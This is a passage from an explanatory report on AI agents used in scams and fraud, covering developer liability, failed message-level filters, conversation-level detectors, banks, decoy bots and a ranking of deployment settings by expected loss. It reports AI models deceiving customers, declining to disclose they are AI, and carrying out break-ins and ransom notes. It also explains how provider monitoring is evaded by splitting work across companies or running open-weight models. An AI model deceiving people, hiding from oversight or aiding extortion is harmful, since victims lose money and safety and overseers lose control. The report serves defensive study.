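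American courts have begun to let claims against developers go forward. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the mother of a boy who died by suicide sued the maker of a companion chatbot. A federal judge in Florida allowed her to argue that the app was a defective product, but the parties settled before a jury decided the question. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California held that a supplier of hiring software could be an employer's agent under discrimination law if the employer had delegated decisions to it. Neither case concerned lies told to close a sale, but together they suggest that a developer can't always avoid a lawsuit by blaming its customer or the user.

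The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make some claims easier. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. But it compensates mainly for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or data. A person who loses only savings to a deceptive agent can't claim under it. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

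Responsibility is harder to assign for open-weight models, because the developer can't recall them after publication and other people can remove their safeguards. Holding the developer responsible for every later scam could end the publication of such models, which researchers and small companies depend on. But the developer knows before publication that it will lose control, which is a reason to test more carefully beforehand. In *Cheap Date?*, open-weight models ran romance scams from start to finish, so a developer would now find it difficult to call this misuse unforeseeable.

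Existing rules mostly distinguish between a model and the finished system. Under the EU's AI Act, an open-source licence doesn't exempt an AI system from Article 5 or Article 50, but a developer that publishes only a model has no duties under Article 50, though the Commission encourages it to make disclosure easier. A company that modifies someone else's generative system and offers it under its own name becomes the provider of the modified system. The Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into its own product can be liable for the software's defects. California's AB 316 makes no exception for open-weight models, but it only removes a defence, and a victim would still have to convince a court that publishing the model was careless or that the model was defective.

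## Why single messages look harmless, and what can detect the whole

Nobody can enforce these laws against an unnoticed deception. An agent that spends weeks befriending someone may never send a message that looks wrong, because a scammer can send the same messages as a real friend, such as "Did you sleep well?"

Gressel and colleagues tested message-level filters, which judge each message alone, on such conversations. They used three that large companies offer to developers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool. Sending victims' real chats to outside companies would have been unethical, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-scam conversations that covered only the contact and trust stages. Each conversation spanned seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day. Three experts on these scams checked 40% of the conversations for realism. GPT-4.1 also wrote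 tax scams, online-shopping scams and ordinary chats for comparison.

The table shows the share of conversations in which a filter flagged at least one message.

| Type of conversation | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's tool | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance scam | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online-shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

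Every flag that filters raised in the romance scams was a mistake, so Gressel and colleagues put the detection rate at zero. In one case, a filter classified "I'm rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment. Each conversation had at least 210 turns, which gave a filter many chances to misclassify a message.

Llama Guard's other results show that it can detect a scam when a single message contains a threat or a suspicious demand. OpenAI's tool and Perspective screen mainly for abusive language and missed every kind of scam, so their failure has little to do with the length of the conversation.

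*SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) tested a newer filter, Qwen3Guard, on deceptive requests in software development. At its strictest setting, it blocked 44% of them and 13% of harmless requests. Llama Guard blocked 12% of the deceptive requests and 3% of the harmless ones. The test didn't include scams, but it suggests that newer filters still miss a lot of deception, even when they are strict enough to block some harmless requests.

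A model could also expose the deception by disclosing that it is an AI. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet never did so when Gressel and colleagues questioned them, but the test covered only those three models and asked every question in a fresh session, not after days of conversation. *RealityTest* (2026) found large differences between models. When people on a simulated social network asked about the persona without directly asking whether it was an AI, Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed that it was one 61% of the time, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Large never did. A scammer can choose a model that does not disclose this, so the safeguard protects people only if nearly every capable model has it.

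### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations is a scam, and compliments make up 11% of messages in scams and 10% in other conversations. A compliment is then 1.1 times as likely in a scam, so seeing a compliment raises the probability of a scam from 0.01% to 0.011%, which is still too low to justify action.

Many such messages can together be strong evidence of a scam. By Bayes' rule, each independent message that is 1.1 times as likely in a scam as in an honest conversation multiplies the odds of a scam by 1.1. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, so after *n* such messages they are 1.1ⁿ to 9,999.

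| Messages seen | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a scam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.011% |
| 24 | 9.8 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 117 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 13,781 | 58% |
| 150 | 1.6 million | 99.4% |

But real messages aren't independent. Someone who pays one compliment is likely to pay another, whether or not they are a scammer, so the tenth compliment adds much less evidence than the first. Suppose the 100 messages fall into ten groups of ten, and every message in a group repeats the same evidence. The 100 messages count as only ten and multiply the odds by 2.6, which leaves the probability of a scam at 0.026%. Software that treated all 100 as independent would still report 58%.

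Messages can also reveal more together than separately. If a man mentions his hospital shift in the first week and his job on an oil rig in the third, each message looks ordinary, but the two contradict each other. A system can detect the contradiction only if it has access to both messages.

### What a detector with a memory can catch

Conversation-level detection means assessing the whole exchange. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a system that keeps a running summary of a conversation, including who the other person claims to be. The system reassesses the conversation every five messages, or every two if something already looks suspicious.

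The test of the system included 128 scam conversations, 110 of them real, and 150 innocent ones. The system caught 126 of the scams (98.4%). The part that classifies single messages caught only 32 on its own, although it had caught every phishing message in a separate set of texts.

The difference was larger in 83 real romance-fraud conversations with a median length of 469 messages. The full system flagged all of them, while its single-message part flagged about 7%. A model that read only the last six messages of each conversation flagged 48%. A model that read each complete transcript did almost as well as the full system, so access to the earlier messages evidently matters more than this particular design. The summary mainly reduces the computation needed to check long conversations.

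The system typically flagged the romance frauds by the sixth message, long before anyone asked for money. But this collection contained no innocent conversations, so a program that flagged every friendly stranger would have scored just as well. When Adnan and colleagues wrote 76 innocent chats that opened the way scams do, the system wrongly flagged five, including two of the ten that began with a wrong number.

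It also wrongly flagged four of the 150 innocent conversations in the main test, or 2.7%. Because innocent conversations vastly outnumber scams, even that rate would make most alerts false. If 100 of every million conversations are scams, the system would catch 98 of them and wrongly flag about 27,000 others, so only one alert in about 275 would be correct. Staff would need about 2,250 hours to check all the alerts at five minutes each.

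For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. A test with 150 innocent conversations can't establish that, because even if it produced no false alarms, the true rate could still be 2%.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. A discreet warning does little harm, though people stop reading warnings that are usually wrong. Closing an account can cut someone off from friends or customers, so it makes sense to look for a different kind of evidence before doing anything that drastic. If a second check were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about 12% of the conversations flagged by both would be scams. With a third such check, 83% of those flagged by all three would be. A second language model reading the same words would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes, but a check of payment records might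 not.

Predicting when a scammer is about to ask for money is a separate problem. *PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turned 11,573 victims' reports to the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation, into step-by-step conversations, and tested whether models could tell after each step that the final stage, such as a request for payment, was about to begin. A program that only counted the steps so far rated a moment just before that stage as riskier than an earlier one 78% of the time. Four general-purpose language models did so 63% to 70% of the time. BERT, a much smaller and older model that the researchers trained on such scams, reached 83%.

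With the alarm set to go off wrongly 10% of the time, warnings came an average of only one or two steps before the final stage. That would leave little time to intervene, although a step in a victim's summary may cover several days.

### What the model and its maker can see

A model can refuse to take part in a scam only if it recognises it. The leading companies' models resisted the complete romance scam in *Cheap Date?*, but eight of the ten models in Squire's furniture test played the seller in almost every conversation.

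Reminders can help when the operator wants the model to be honest, but a scammer would leave them out. In *SWE-DeceptionBench*, adding a reminder lowered four models' average deception rate from 79% to 40% on the requests used to test the filters, although Kimi K2.6 still deceived 83% of the time.

The model's maker can look at everything an account or group of accounts does, not just a single conversation. Schneier's *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the Cambodian scam network, which shows why this helps. A novelist might need a fake dating profile, a police officer or a forged passport, but it is much harder to think of an innocent reason for a group of users to need all three.

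OpenAI and Anthropic have published many cases in which this kind of monitoring worked, but those cases can't show what share of operations they missed. An operator can also divide the work among several companies' models, as the Chinese dating-app studio did, so that no company sees the whole operation. If the operator runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the model's maker sees none of it.

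### What messaging platforms and banks can see

A messaging platform can see the scammer's account whichever model writes the messages. In the Chatterbox experiment, 4,725 scammer accounts contacted the personas on Truth Social and Bluesky. Among the 568 that Spokoyny and colleagues talked to, the median account was 60 days old and had 18 followers. A platform can check an account's age and follower count without reading any messages, but many honest newcomers have similar accounts.

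Scammers also tend to try to move the conversation to another app before the evidence has built up. They did so in 63% of Chatterbox's conversations, typically within the first 24 messages and long before any payment details appeared. In the example above, 24 messages would raise the probability of a scam to only 0.1%.

The scammers most often moved conversations to WhatsApp, which uses end-to-end encryption, so only the participants can read the messages. WhatsApp can still act when a user reports a message or when one number contacts hundreds of strangers, but it can't compare what someone said about their job in May with what they say in June. The social network where the two people met has only the beginning of the conversation.

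A bank sees almost none of the conversation, but it can see the payment even if the scammer uses encryption or an open-weight model. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) describes how banks look for mule accounts, which receive stolen money for scammers. Banks check for unusual transactions and behaviour, and compare accounts with reports from victims and other institutions. One transfer to a stranger may look normal, but a bank has good reason to stop the transfer if it knows the same account has taken money from three other victims.

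Such checks could prevent a lot of harm. In 2024, Americans lost more money to scams through bank transfers and cryptocurrency than through all other payment methods combined, according to Federal Trade Commission figures that Siadati and colleagues cite. But there is little public evidence of how often banks' checks stop a long scam. The victim makes the payment willingly and may insist that it is a sound investment, especially after withdrawing a small profit. If the money goes to the victim's own account at a cryptocurrency exchange first, the bank may never see the scammer's account.

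### Tools for the person being deceived

Only the target sees the whole conversation, even when it moves between apps, and the target can let a defensive program read it too. *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models would protect someone looking for a home to rent, using 240 scam conversations and 60 legitimate ones, all invented. As each conversation went on, the model could let it continue, advise the user to verify something, warn them or tell them to stop.

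| Model | Intervened in scams | Intervened in legitimate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.0% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 0% |

Every time Claude intervened, it did so before the scammer asked for documents or money. Llama intervened more often in legitimate conversations than in scams, so a renter would have been better off without it.

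The models also had to identify what was wrong. In 60 of the scams, the contact might be a real person but had no right to offer that home. Claude intervened in 51 of these, but it correctly identified the problem in only 16 of its first interventions. A wrong explanation could be dangerous, because a renter who is told that the letting agent may be an impostor, and then confirms that the agent exists, may feel safe enough to pay.

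The conversations were fixed in advance, so the scammers couldn't respond to the advice. A real scammer might tell the renter that these apps flag everyone. After three weeks of friendly conversation, the renter may trust the scammer more than the app.

Gressel and colleagues suggest that people could test a suspicious contact with tasks that language models do badly, such as certain kinds of counting. Such tests go out of date as models improve. They would also falsely reassure people who are talking to a human scammer, and it is often a human who finally asks for the money.

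### Decoys that talk to scammers

Defenders can have agents pose as victims rather than wait for real victims to report a scam. Researchers built Chatterbox to collect complete conversations, which are scarce because few victims publish theirs. Its personas liked and reposted popular content, then waited for strangers to write to them. Spokoyny and colleagues analysed conversations of at least ten turns, which averaged 44 messages over eight days.

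When a scammer asked for money, the persona pretended to be willing to pay but bad with technology. It might say it had forgotten a password, which prompted the scammer to suggest another way to pay and so reveal another account. But cryptocurrency addresses appeared in only 2.9% of conversations, or 7.7% of those that moved to WhatsApp. The language model cost about $2 a day at its busiest, excluding the staff who approved messages. Those staff would be the main obstacle to running thousands of these conversations.

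The researchers hope that others will use the transcripts to train detectors and trace payments. Their university's ethics board let them deceive the scammers without asking for consent. To avoid drawing in innocent people, Chatterbox never contacted anyone first, and staff ended any conversation that didn't look like a scam.

Siadati and colleagues studied a system that sent the first message to 2,638 email addresses that scammers had used. It got replies from 48.7% of them. About half of the addresses that didn't reply had already stopped working, so a decoy has to act quickly. The system got scammers to disclose information at a rate of about 32%, and its operators passed details such as mule account numbers to banks. A person checked every message before the system sent it.

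In *The Imitation Game*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a decoy bot on Telegram against sellers in illicit video-chat scams. It reached 53 of them across 98 groups, and in more than 56% of the interactions it kept up a conversation without the scammer noticing it was a bot.

Companies now run decoys on a much larger scale. *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time* (Lacsina, October 2026) reports that agents from the Australian company Apate had held 2.5 million conversations with suspected scammers. The telecoms company TPG has diverted nearly 590,000 suspicious calls to them, and Commonwealth Bank is also a client. The agents collect bank account numbers, cryptocurrency wallets and fraudulent websites. Apate says this has helped clients identify fraud before customers lost money, but the article gives no figure for prevented losses.

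Seventeen years spread over 2.5 million conversations averages about three and a half minutes each. Most of them must be brief calls and messages, much shorter than the weeks-long relationships that Chatterbox recorded.

Wasting a scammer's time also works best when the scammer is human. A decoy that occupies a worker for an hour keeps the worker from calling someone else, whereas an AI agent can talk to the decoy and its other targets at once, for a few cents. If scammers switch to agents, decoys will be useful mainly for the account numbers they collect. Until then, decoys also pose an ethical problem, because many of the workers are trafficking victims who could be hurt for missing their quotas if a decoy leads them on for weeks.

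### Whether anyone should read whole conversations

The longer a detector follows a conversation, the more private information it collects about people who have done nothing wrong, including their illnesses, affairs, debts and secrets others have told them. At the error rate calculated above, a service that scanned everyone's messages would send staff about 275 innocent conversations for every real scam. It would also hold a summary of each conversation, which thieves, employers or governments might want for other reasons. An encrypted service would have to break its promise not to read users' messages, or scan them on users' phones before encrypting them.

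A check is much easier to justify when the target asks for it. The detector is nearly useless when it scans everybody, but its alerts would be correct more often on requested checks, because people are more likely to submit conversations that already worry them. If one in ten of those conversations is a scam, and the detector wrongly flags 6.6% of the rest, as it did with the innocent chats written to resemble scams, then 62% of its alerts would be correct.

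One person's consent to a check doesn't cover the other person in the conversation. If that other person turns out to be a real friend, a company now has their secrets. Some victims will never ask for a check because they have no doubts. For them, the last protection may be a bank that delays an unusual transfer, which it can do without reading any messages.

The most private detector would run on the target's own device. Adnan and colleagues chose open-weight models partly so that users wouldn't have to send intimate conversations to an outside company, whose data storage rules could change at any time. But their main model has 671 billion parameters, far too many for a phone or an ordinary laptop. The two models in the housing test that might fit on a laptop, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, protected renters worst. Both are old, and newer small models may do better, but for now someone who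 wants good protection will probably have to send the conversation to a company's server.

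## Which deployment settings matter most

Banks, platforms and regulators can't watch every conversation equally closely, so they need a way to compare the settings in which an agent might deceive people. A simple measure multiplies four factors:

*expected loss = people reached × chance of success × loss per success × share not stopped or recovered*

Success here means the target agrees to pay. The last factor is the share of the agreed money that nobody blocks or recovers. The table covers two invented cases. In the first, agents befriend strangers on messaging apps. In the second, agents pose as suppliers or executives and write to employees who can make company payments.

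| Factor | Consumer messaging | Company payments |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 100,000 | 200 |
| Chance of success | 0.1% | 1% |
| Loss per success | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Share not stopped or recovered | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| **Expected loss** | **$450,000** | **$500,000** |

Halving any one factor halves the loss, so a defender should look for the factor that is easiest to reduce. In consumer messaging, that is probably reach. An operator needs many accounts to contact 100,000 strangers, and a platform that stopped 90% of the messages would cut the expected loss to $45,000. To get the same result, banks would have to block or refund 91% of the money instead of 10%.

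In company payments, 200 well-chosen messages look like ordinary business, so a platform would see little that is suspicious. But the company controls its own payments and can check requests before paying. If a second employee called the supplier on a number already on file, and this caught nine in ten of the false requests that now get through, the expected loss would fall to $50,000.

Company losses are also uneven, which the average doesn't show. If the 200 attempts are independent, there is a 13% chance that none succeeds, and a lucky company might conclude that it doesn't need the phone call. In the consumer case, about 100 people agree to pay, so a period without victims is practically impossible.

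Measuring harm by money lost leaves out a lot, including the weeks that people who never pay may spend in a false relationship. The Romance Scam Research Center's *Psychological and Financial Harms*, a review of research, describes victims who lost their sense of safety and a relationship they valued, and finds that harm can occur without any payment. The measure also treats a $5,000 loss the same for a pensioner with $6,000 in savings as for a company with millions.

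### What raises each factor

An agent is more likely to deceive a target who already trusts the person it is imitating. *UK Social Media Scam Losses Soar 400% as Hackers Hijack Accounts* (Puri, 2026) reports that British losses from hacked email and social media accounts rose 417% to £6.3 million in 2025–26, as criminals went after the account owners' contacts. These losses are still small, up from only about £1.2 million, but a hacked account also contains old messages that an agent could use to copy the owner's style.

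Dependence also makes deception more likely to succeed, because a target may carry on after noticing that something is wrong. Linderman (2026), in *She knew he wasn’t real. She was in love with him anyway*, describes Jean Booth, who sat in a Thai restaurant waiting for a boyfriend called Donnie to fly in. They had never met or spoken on the phone, and part of her knew he wouldn't come. Hours later he wrote that he couldn't get a ticket, and asked her for money again. Warnings and AI disclosures may do little for someone like her, who already partly knows the truth.

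A private channel keeps out anyone who might object. Lloyds Bank's *The seven words that reveal you're talking to a scammer* describes Helen, who believed she was helping a police investigation. The scammers told her not to contact her bank or talk to anyone. Over five months, she bought £188,000 of gold in eight purchases and gave it to a man she thought was an undercover officer.

Helen's handover of the gold was also irreversible. She had paid a jeweller, so once the supposed officer collected the gold, the bank had no scammer's account to freeze. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Romance fraud* explains that even ordinary bank transfers used to be hard to recover in Britain, because victims had authorised them. The 2024 refund rules reduced the share of losses that victims bear, but only for certain kinds of payment.

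Successful deception causes larger losses when the person deceived can authorise payments. According to *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025), an employee in Hong Kong authorised transfers of about $25.6 million in 2024 after a video meeting in which every other participant was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person. The employee may not have been especially gullible, since seeing several colleagues on screen would normally be a reasonable check.

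People are starting to give their own agents this authority. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* (2026), from the British security think tank RUSI, warns that fraudsters may need to fool only the AI a person asks for help. It also cites a 370% rise in British fraud reports that name AI as an enabler. The rise probably reflects both more use of AI and more suspicion of it, because victims often can't tell whether AI wrote the messages.

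When verification comes late, one successful deception can lead to many payments. TSB's *Money sent to romance scammers jumps 37 percent in a year* (2026) reports that the average false relationship lasts 95 days and involves 11 payments. *Banks need to help 'break the spell' of romance scams*, a review by the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, found that banks sometimes missed chances to step in during such scams. One victim whose case it examined had lost more than £428,000.

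### How trust can attract fraud

In September 2026, Xieyu Yin and Fenghua Wen, economists at Central South University, built a model around late verification. Their paper, *When Trust Attracts Fraud*, begins, "Trust can attract fraud when it delays verification" (quoted in SmarterArticles, *Romance Fraud Targets Gen Z*, 2026). The model is about sellers, signals and markets, and doesn't mention dating.

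Yin and Wen argue that trust can affect how many fraudsters turn up, in addition to its more familiar effect of making a target easier to fool. As a simple example, separate from their model, suppose a scammer spends $1,000 on each false relationship, and the target sends $500 at a time until they check who the scammer is.

| When the target checks | Scammer collects | Scammer's profit |
|---|---|---|
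| Before paying | $0 | −$1,000 |
| After 1 payment | $500 | −$500 |
| After 2 payments | $1,000 | $0 |
| After 5 payments | $2,500 | $1,500 |
| After 11 payments | $5,500 | $4,500 |

Few scammers will try a scam that loses money because most people check after the first payment. If most people wait until the eleventh, the scam pays well and others will copy it. A trusting community can therefore attract scammers who would have ignored a suspicious one.

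Cheap agents make scams more profitable. If an agent cuts the cost of a scam to $100, the scammer makes a $400 profit even from a target who checks after one payment. The scam then loses money only if someone checks before any money moves.

Many people don't check that early. SmarterArticles cites a 2023 survey of 2,000 British adults by UK Finance, the banks' trade association. Of those aged 18 to 24, 91% were confident they could spot a fake request for personal information, but only 27% said they would always check whether an unexpected contact could be trusted. More than 60% of people over 55 said they would. The survey was about impersonation scams, so it may not describe how people behave after three weeks of friendly conversation.

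Changing when checks happen is easier than making people less trusting, which wouldn't help much anyway because most strangers on a dating site are honest and suspicion does harm of its own. *Institutionalizing Trust in Data Exchange* (2026) simulated a market in which a dishonest seller could sell the same bad data to several buyers at once. Sharing records and verifying identities reduced the number of dishonest sellers, but only a check before the trade limited the damage from each fraud, to about 1.2 victims compared with 3.0 without the check. An agent that holds hundreds of conversations has the same advantage as that seller, since it can take money from many people before the first of them complains.

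*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) reaches similar advice from a different argument, recommending safeguards at the point where a person decides whether to act on a request, rather than relying on people or software to detect a synthetic voice or face. The paper is conceptual and does not test its hypotheses. Its advice is still practical, because calling a known number to verify a request works just as well when the scammer's voice is real.

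### Dating apps and private messages

The most recent British figures on romance fraud come from Lloyds Banking Group. Its customers reported 24% more romance scams in the year to 31 August 2026 than in the year before, but the average loss fell 20% to £4,078, according to Hits Radio's *Surge in reports of romance scams among Gen Z*. These figures suggest that the total loss barely changed, since 1.24 × 0.80 is 0.99.

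Reports rose 59% among people aged 18 to 24 and 39% among those aged 25 to 34. Yet victims over 65 lost 55% of the money, and those aged 75 to 84 lost an average of £9,051, up 19%. A bank trying to prevent the largest losses would still focus on older customers, while a dating app trying to reduce the number of people deceived would pay more attention to the young. Barclays figures from 2024, cited by Penningtons Manches Cooper, show a similar split by sex. Men made up nearly 60% of victims but lost £3,500 on average, compared with £8,900 for women, so women lost more in total.

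SmarterArticles points out that the Lloyds material reported in the press didn't include the number of cases in each age group, so a 59% rise could represent few people. More victims may also have been willing to come forward. Even in this setting, which is the best measured, two national estimates of losses in 2025 differ by more than a factor of two. *Romance fraud costs UK victims £102 million as cases rise sharply*, from the national reporting service Report Fraud, counts 10,784 reports, with an average loss of £9,500. UK Finance, which counts losses at its member firms, gives a total of £39.2 million.

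None of these figures separates scams run by agents from scams run by humans. The strongest evidence that agents can work at this scale is still the Chinese studio's dating apps. The equipment is also cheap. *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the security firm Human Security bought and took apart a phone farm, a set of phones that lets one person control many accounts. The firm estimated that a scam operation could run one for $2,790 a month. The average loss in Report Fraud's data would cover more than four months of that cost.

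Human Security also says a bot can sustain hundreds of romance-scam conversations at once. That is plausible, but the firm sells protection against bots, and taking apart a phone farm doesn't show how many targets pay.

### Phone calls

An attacker who imitates a familiar voice can skip weeks of building trust. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia notes that criminals used to spend two or three days on emails and approvals before a fraudulent company transfer went through. Attacks now take seconds or minutes, but many companies' controls are still designed for attacks that take hours or days. In a 2020 case recounted in *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust*, a bank manager approved a $35 million transfer after a call in what he believed was a client's voice.

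These frauds are severe, but they don't show an agent deceiving anyone over a long conversation. AI supplied the faces and voices, and there is no sign in the accounts that it also planned the calls. In Helen's case, the deception did last five months, and it cost about 46 times the average romance-scam loss at Lloyds Bank, but the bank doesn't attribute the calls to AI.

An agent that could do what Helen's caller did would remove the main limit on such scams, which is the number of skilled callers. Phone calls belong high on a list of fraud risks, but how much agents add to that risk is less certain until there is evidence that they can do this. A rule that no phone call alone can authorise a large payment would help whether or not agents can do this, because it reduces the loss from each successful scam.

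### Companion apps

The company behind a companion app may operate lawfully, and its users usually know that the companion is artificial. They return because they like it. The agent therefore talks privately with users, who often depend on it, without having to hide that it is an AI.

Each user usually loses a modest sum. Suppose an app has a million users and manipulates 1% of them into paying $20 a month for a year longer than they otherwise would. If nobody gets a refund, these 10,000 users lose $240 each and $2.4 million in total, which is about five times the loss in either invented scam.

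Harm to children should not be measured in money, because a 13-year-old who pays nothing may still withdraw from friends, hide distress from their parents or follow dangerous advice, and the worst outcomes are irreversible. The Florida lawsuit against Character Technologies and Adam's Law in California each followed the suicide of a teenager who had been talking to a chatbot, but neither shows how often companion apps manipulate children.

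If a companion app harmed only a few susceptible users, as the therapy chatbot did in Williams and colleagues' experiment, the average satisfaction score across all its users would still look fine. To find the harm, a developer would have to test separately how the app treats lonely or very young users.

Telling a child that the companion is artificial may not weaken the child's attachment, just as Jean Booth's doubts didn't end hers. Limits on memory, notifications and time address dependence directly, and they also protect users who never pay, whom a check on payments would miss.

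### Remote jobs and help desks

In job fraud, the employer pays a salary for as long as the deception lasts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean operatives who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies. They seemed unable to do basic technical tasks or communicate professionally without it. Frontend development (building the parts of a website or app that users see) made up 61% of their activity and other programming 26%, leaving at most 13% for interviews and everything else. So once hired, they spent most of their effort doing the job.

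Job fraud is hard to detect when the employer receives acceptable work on time. The loss is also hard to calculate, because the employer gets code for its money, but the salary helps fund North Korea's weapons programmes and the false employee has access to the company's systems. The operatives were people who relied heavily on a model, so this is AI-assisted fraud and not yet a case of an agent holding a job.

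Criminals also use fake jobs to rob applicants. The number of employment-scam victims rose 258%, according to a report by the fraud-detection company BioCatch, covered by Puri (2026) in *Nine in 10 Banking Scams Now Start on Mobile*. It is hard to judge how common the scam is from that percentage without knowing the number of victims.

Help-desk staff rarely send money, but they can reset passwords, which can give an attacker access to a company's systems. The Philadelphia Fed lists internal help-desk chats among the places where criminals use generated voices, video and text in real time. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft, who used phone calls, emails and imitation web domains to trick employees into giving them access. In one break-in, they started with a single stolen developer token, which works like a password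 for software, and took full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they breached a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

A payment limit wouldn't have helped these companies, because the attackers gained access and took data. A company can instead require a second check before any reset and restrict what each account can reach. Anthropic credits AI with much of the technical work after the break-ins, but gives no evidence that an agent made the phone calls.

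### Extortion and ransom talks

Extortion mostly relies on coercion. The threat to publish stolen files is often true, and it works because the victim believes it. The extortionist may be lying, however, when promising to delete the files after payment, and the victim has no way to check.

Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. Claude broke into networks, read stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, and wrote ransom notes with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, and were occasionally higher. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone paid.

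Later demands were larger. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian-speaking criminal who stole about 26 gigabytes from one company and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for the data, from the victim or other buyers. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates posted a technology provider's stolen data on a public website to pressure the provider to pay.

In these cases the agent mainly contributed the break-in and the analysis. A ransom negotiation can last for days, and an agent could conduct dozens at once, but Anthropic describes only ransom notes and pricing plans, not any negotiation between Claude and a victim. One worrying plan from 2025 listed blackmailing individuals named in the stolen files as an alternative to blackmailing the organisation. Human negotiators would rarely find it worthwhile to pursue each donor or patient for a small sum, but agents could use one stolen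 database to hold thousands of separate conversations.

A company reduces this risk mainly by keeping less data and noticing the theft early. Backups let it keep working after an attack, but they don't make leaked files private again.

### Sales, customer service and advice

Agents that serve customers reach huge numbers of people, and their operators may not want to deceive anyone. *FraudBench* (Kolt, 2026) tested 20 models on 159 scenarios based on American court cases. Each scenario gave the model an opportunity to mislead someone but no instruction to do so. For example, a model might have to decide whether to describe product tests as "independent" when the company had paid for them.

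| What the model did | Share of fraudulent responses |
|---|---|
| Advised the user | 3.0% |
| Drafted a message for the user to send | 14.7% |
| Acted on the user's behalf | 21.4% |

When an agent acts alone, there is also no user to catch the problem before it reaches customers. If users noticed and corrected half of the fraudulent drafts, fraud would reach customers in about 7% of cases, a third of the rate for agents that act directly. Operators can influence these rates through their instructions, since telling the models to obey the law reduced fraud and telling them to maximise profits increased it.

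The 21.4% doesn't apply to ordinary sales conversations, because Kolt chose situations in which real companies had ended up in court. The rates for individual models also ranged from nearly zero to over 40%. A more general finding is that the models concealed facts more often than they misstated them. Customers can check a false claim about a battery more easily than they can discover a regulator's investigation that nobody mentioned.

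Most customers who are misled in a sale lose little, and some get refunds. Bad financial advice can cost more and take longer to discover. Suppose an agent steers someone into putting $20,000 in a fund that charges one percentage point more a year than a similar one. After 20 years, the extra fees come to about $4,000 even if the investment never grows. No bank would flag the fees, because no single payment looks wrong.

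In health, the main harm may be a delayed diagnosis. The evidence on both kinds of advice comes mostly from experiments, and Akbulut and colleagues' results differed so much between finance and health that results in one don't reliably predict results in the other. An honest adviser can also prevent losses by warning someone about a scam, so restricting these agents would take away useful help, unlike banning a fake dating profile.

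### Ranking the settings

The table ranks the settings by total financial loss, giving documented losses more weight than possible ones. The last column shows the ranking if severe harm to one person counts for more. Both rankings are judgements, since no single set of figures covers all seven settings.

| Setting | Reach | Severity for one target | Reversibility | Strength of evidence | Rank by harm to one person |
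|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dating and private messaging | Very wide | Often thousands of pounds, sometimes life savings | Low | Strong on losses, moderate on agents | 2 |
| 2. Phone calls | Wide | From small sums to millions | Low after the money moves | Good on individual cases, weak on agents | 3 |
| 3. Extortion | Narrow | Demands up to $2.5 million | Very low for leaked data | Good on break-ins, weak on negotiation by agents | 5 |
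| 4. Remote jobs and help desks | Narrow | Salaries, stolen data, control of systems | Mixed: access yes, copied data no | Good on AI assistance, weak on agents | 6 |
| 5. Customer service and sales | Very wide | Usually small | Fairly high if the customer notices | Good in tests, weak in real businesses | 7 |
| 6. Financial and health advice | Very wide | From extra fees to serious illness | Mixed for money, often low for health | Experiments only | 4 |
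| 7. Companion apps | Wide | Usually small sums, but possible lasting harm or death | High for subscriptions, low for harm to a child | Weak on how often harm occurs | 1 |

Dating and private messaging ranks first because it reaches many people, the losses are large, and agents have already held these conversations with real people. Phone calls rank above extortion mainly because more people are exposed to them. Extortion ranks above job fraud because the known demands are much larger than a salary, though nobody knows how many victims paid.

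Sales and advice are low on the list because no one has measured the losses from deception in these settings, and those losses could be large. If agents held ten million sales conversations and 1% of them cost a customer $80, customers would lose $8 million in total.

Of the two invented cases, the company one was slightly worse in dollars, but the consumer one is far worse when each loss is measured against what the victim owns. Suppose the 100 consumers each have $20,000 in savings and lose an average of $4,500, or 22.5%. Together, they lose the equivalent of 22.5 people's entire savings. If the two companies each have $50 million in assets and lose $250,000, or 0.5%, their combined loss is equivalent to 1% of one company's assets.

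The calculation understates the harm from attacks on organisations, because people bear those losses too. A small firm may lay off staff after an attack, and a hospital may have to delay treatment. Extortion would move up the second ranking if criminals began to blackmail patients individually.

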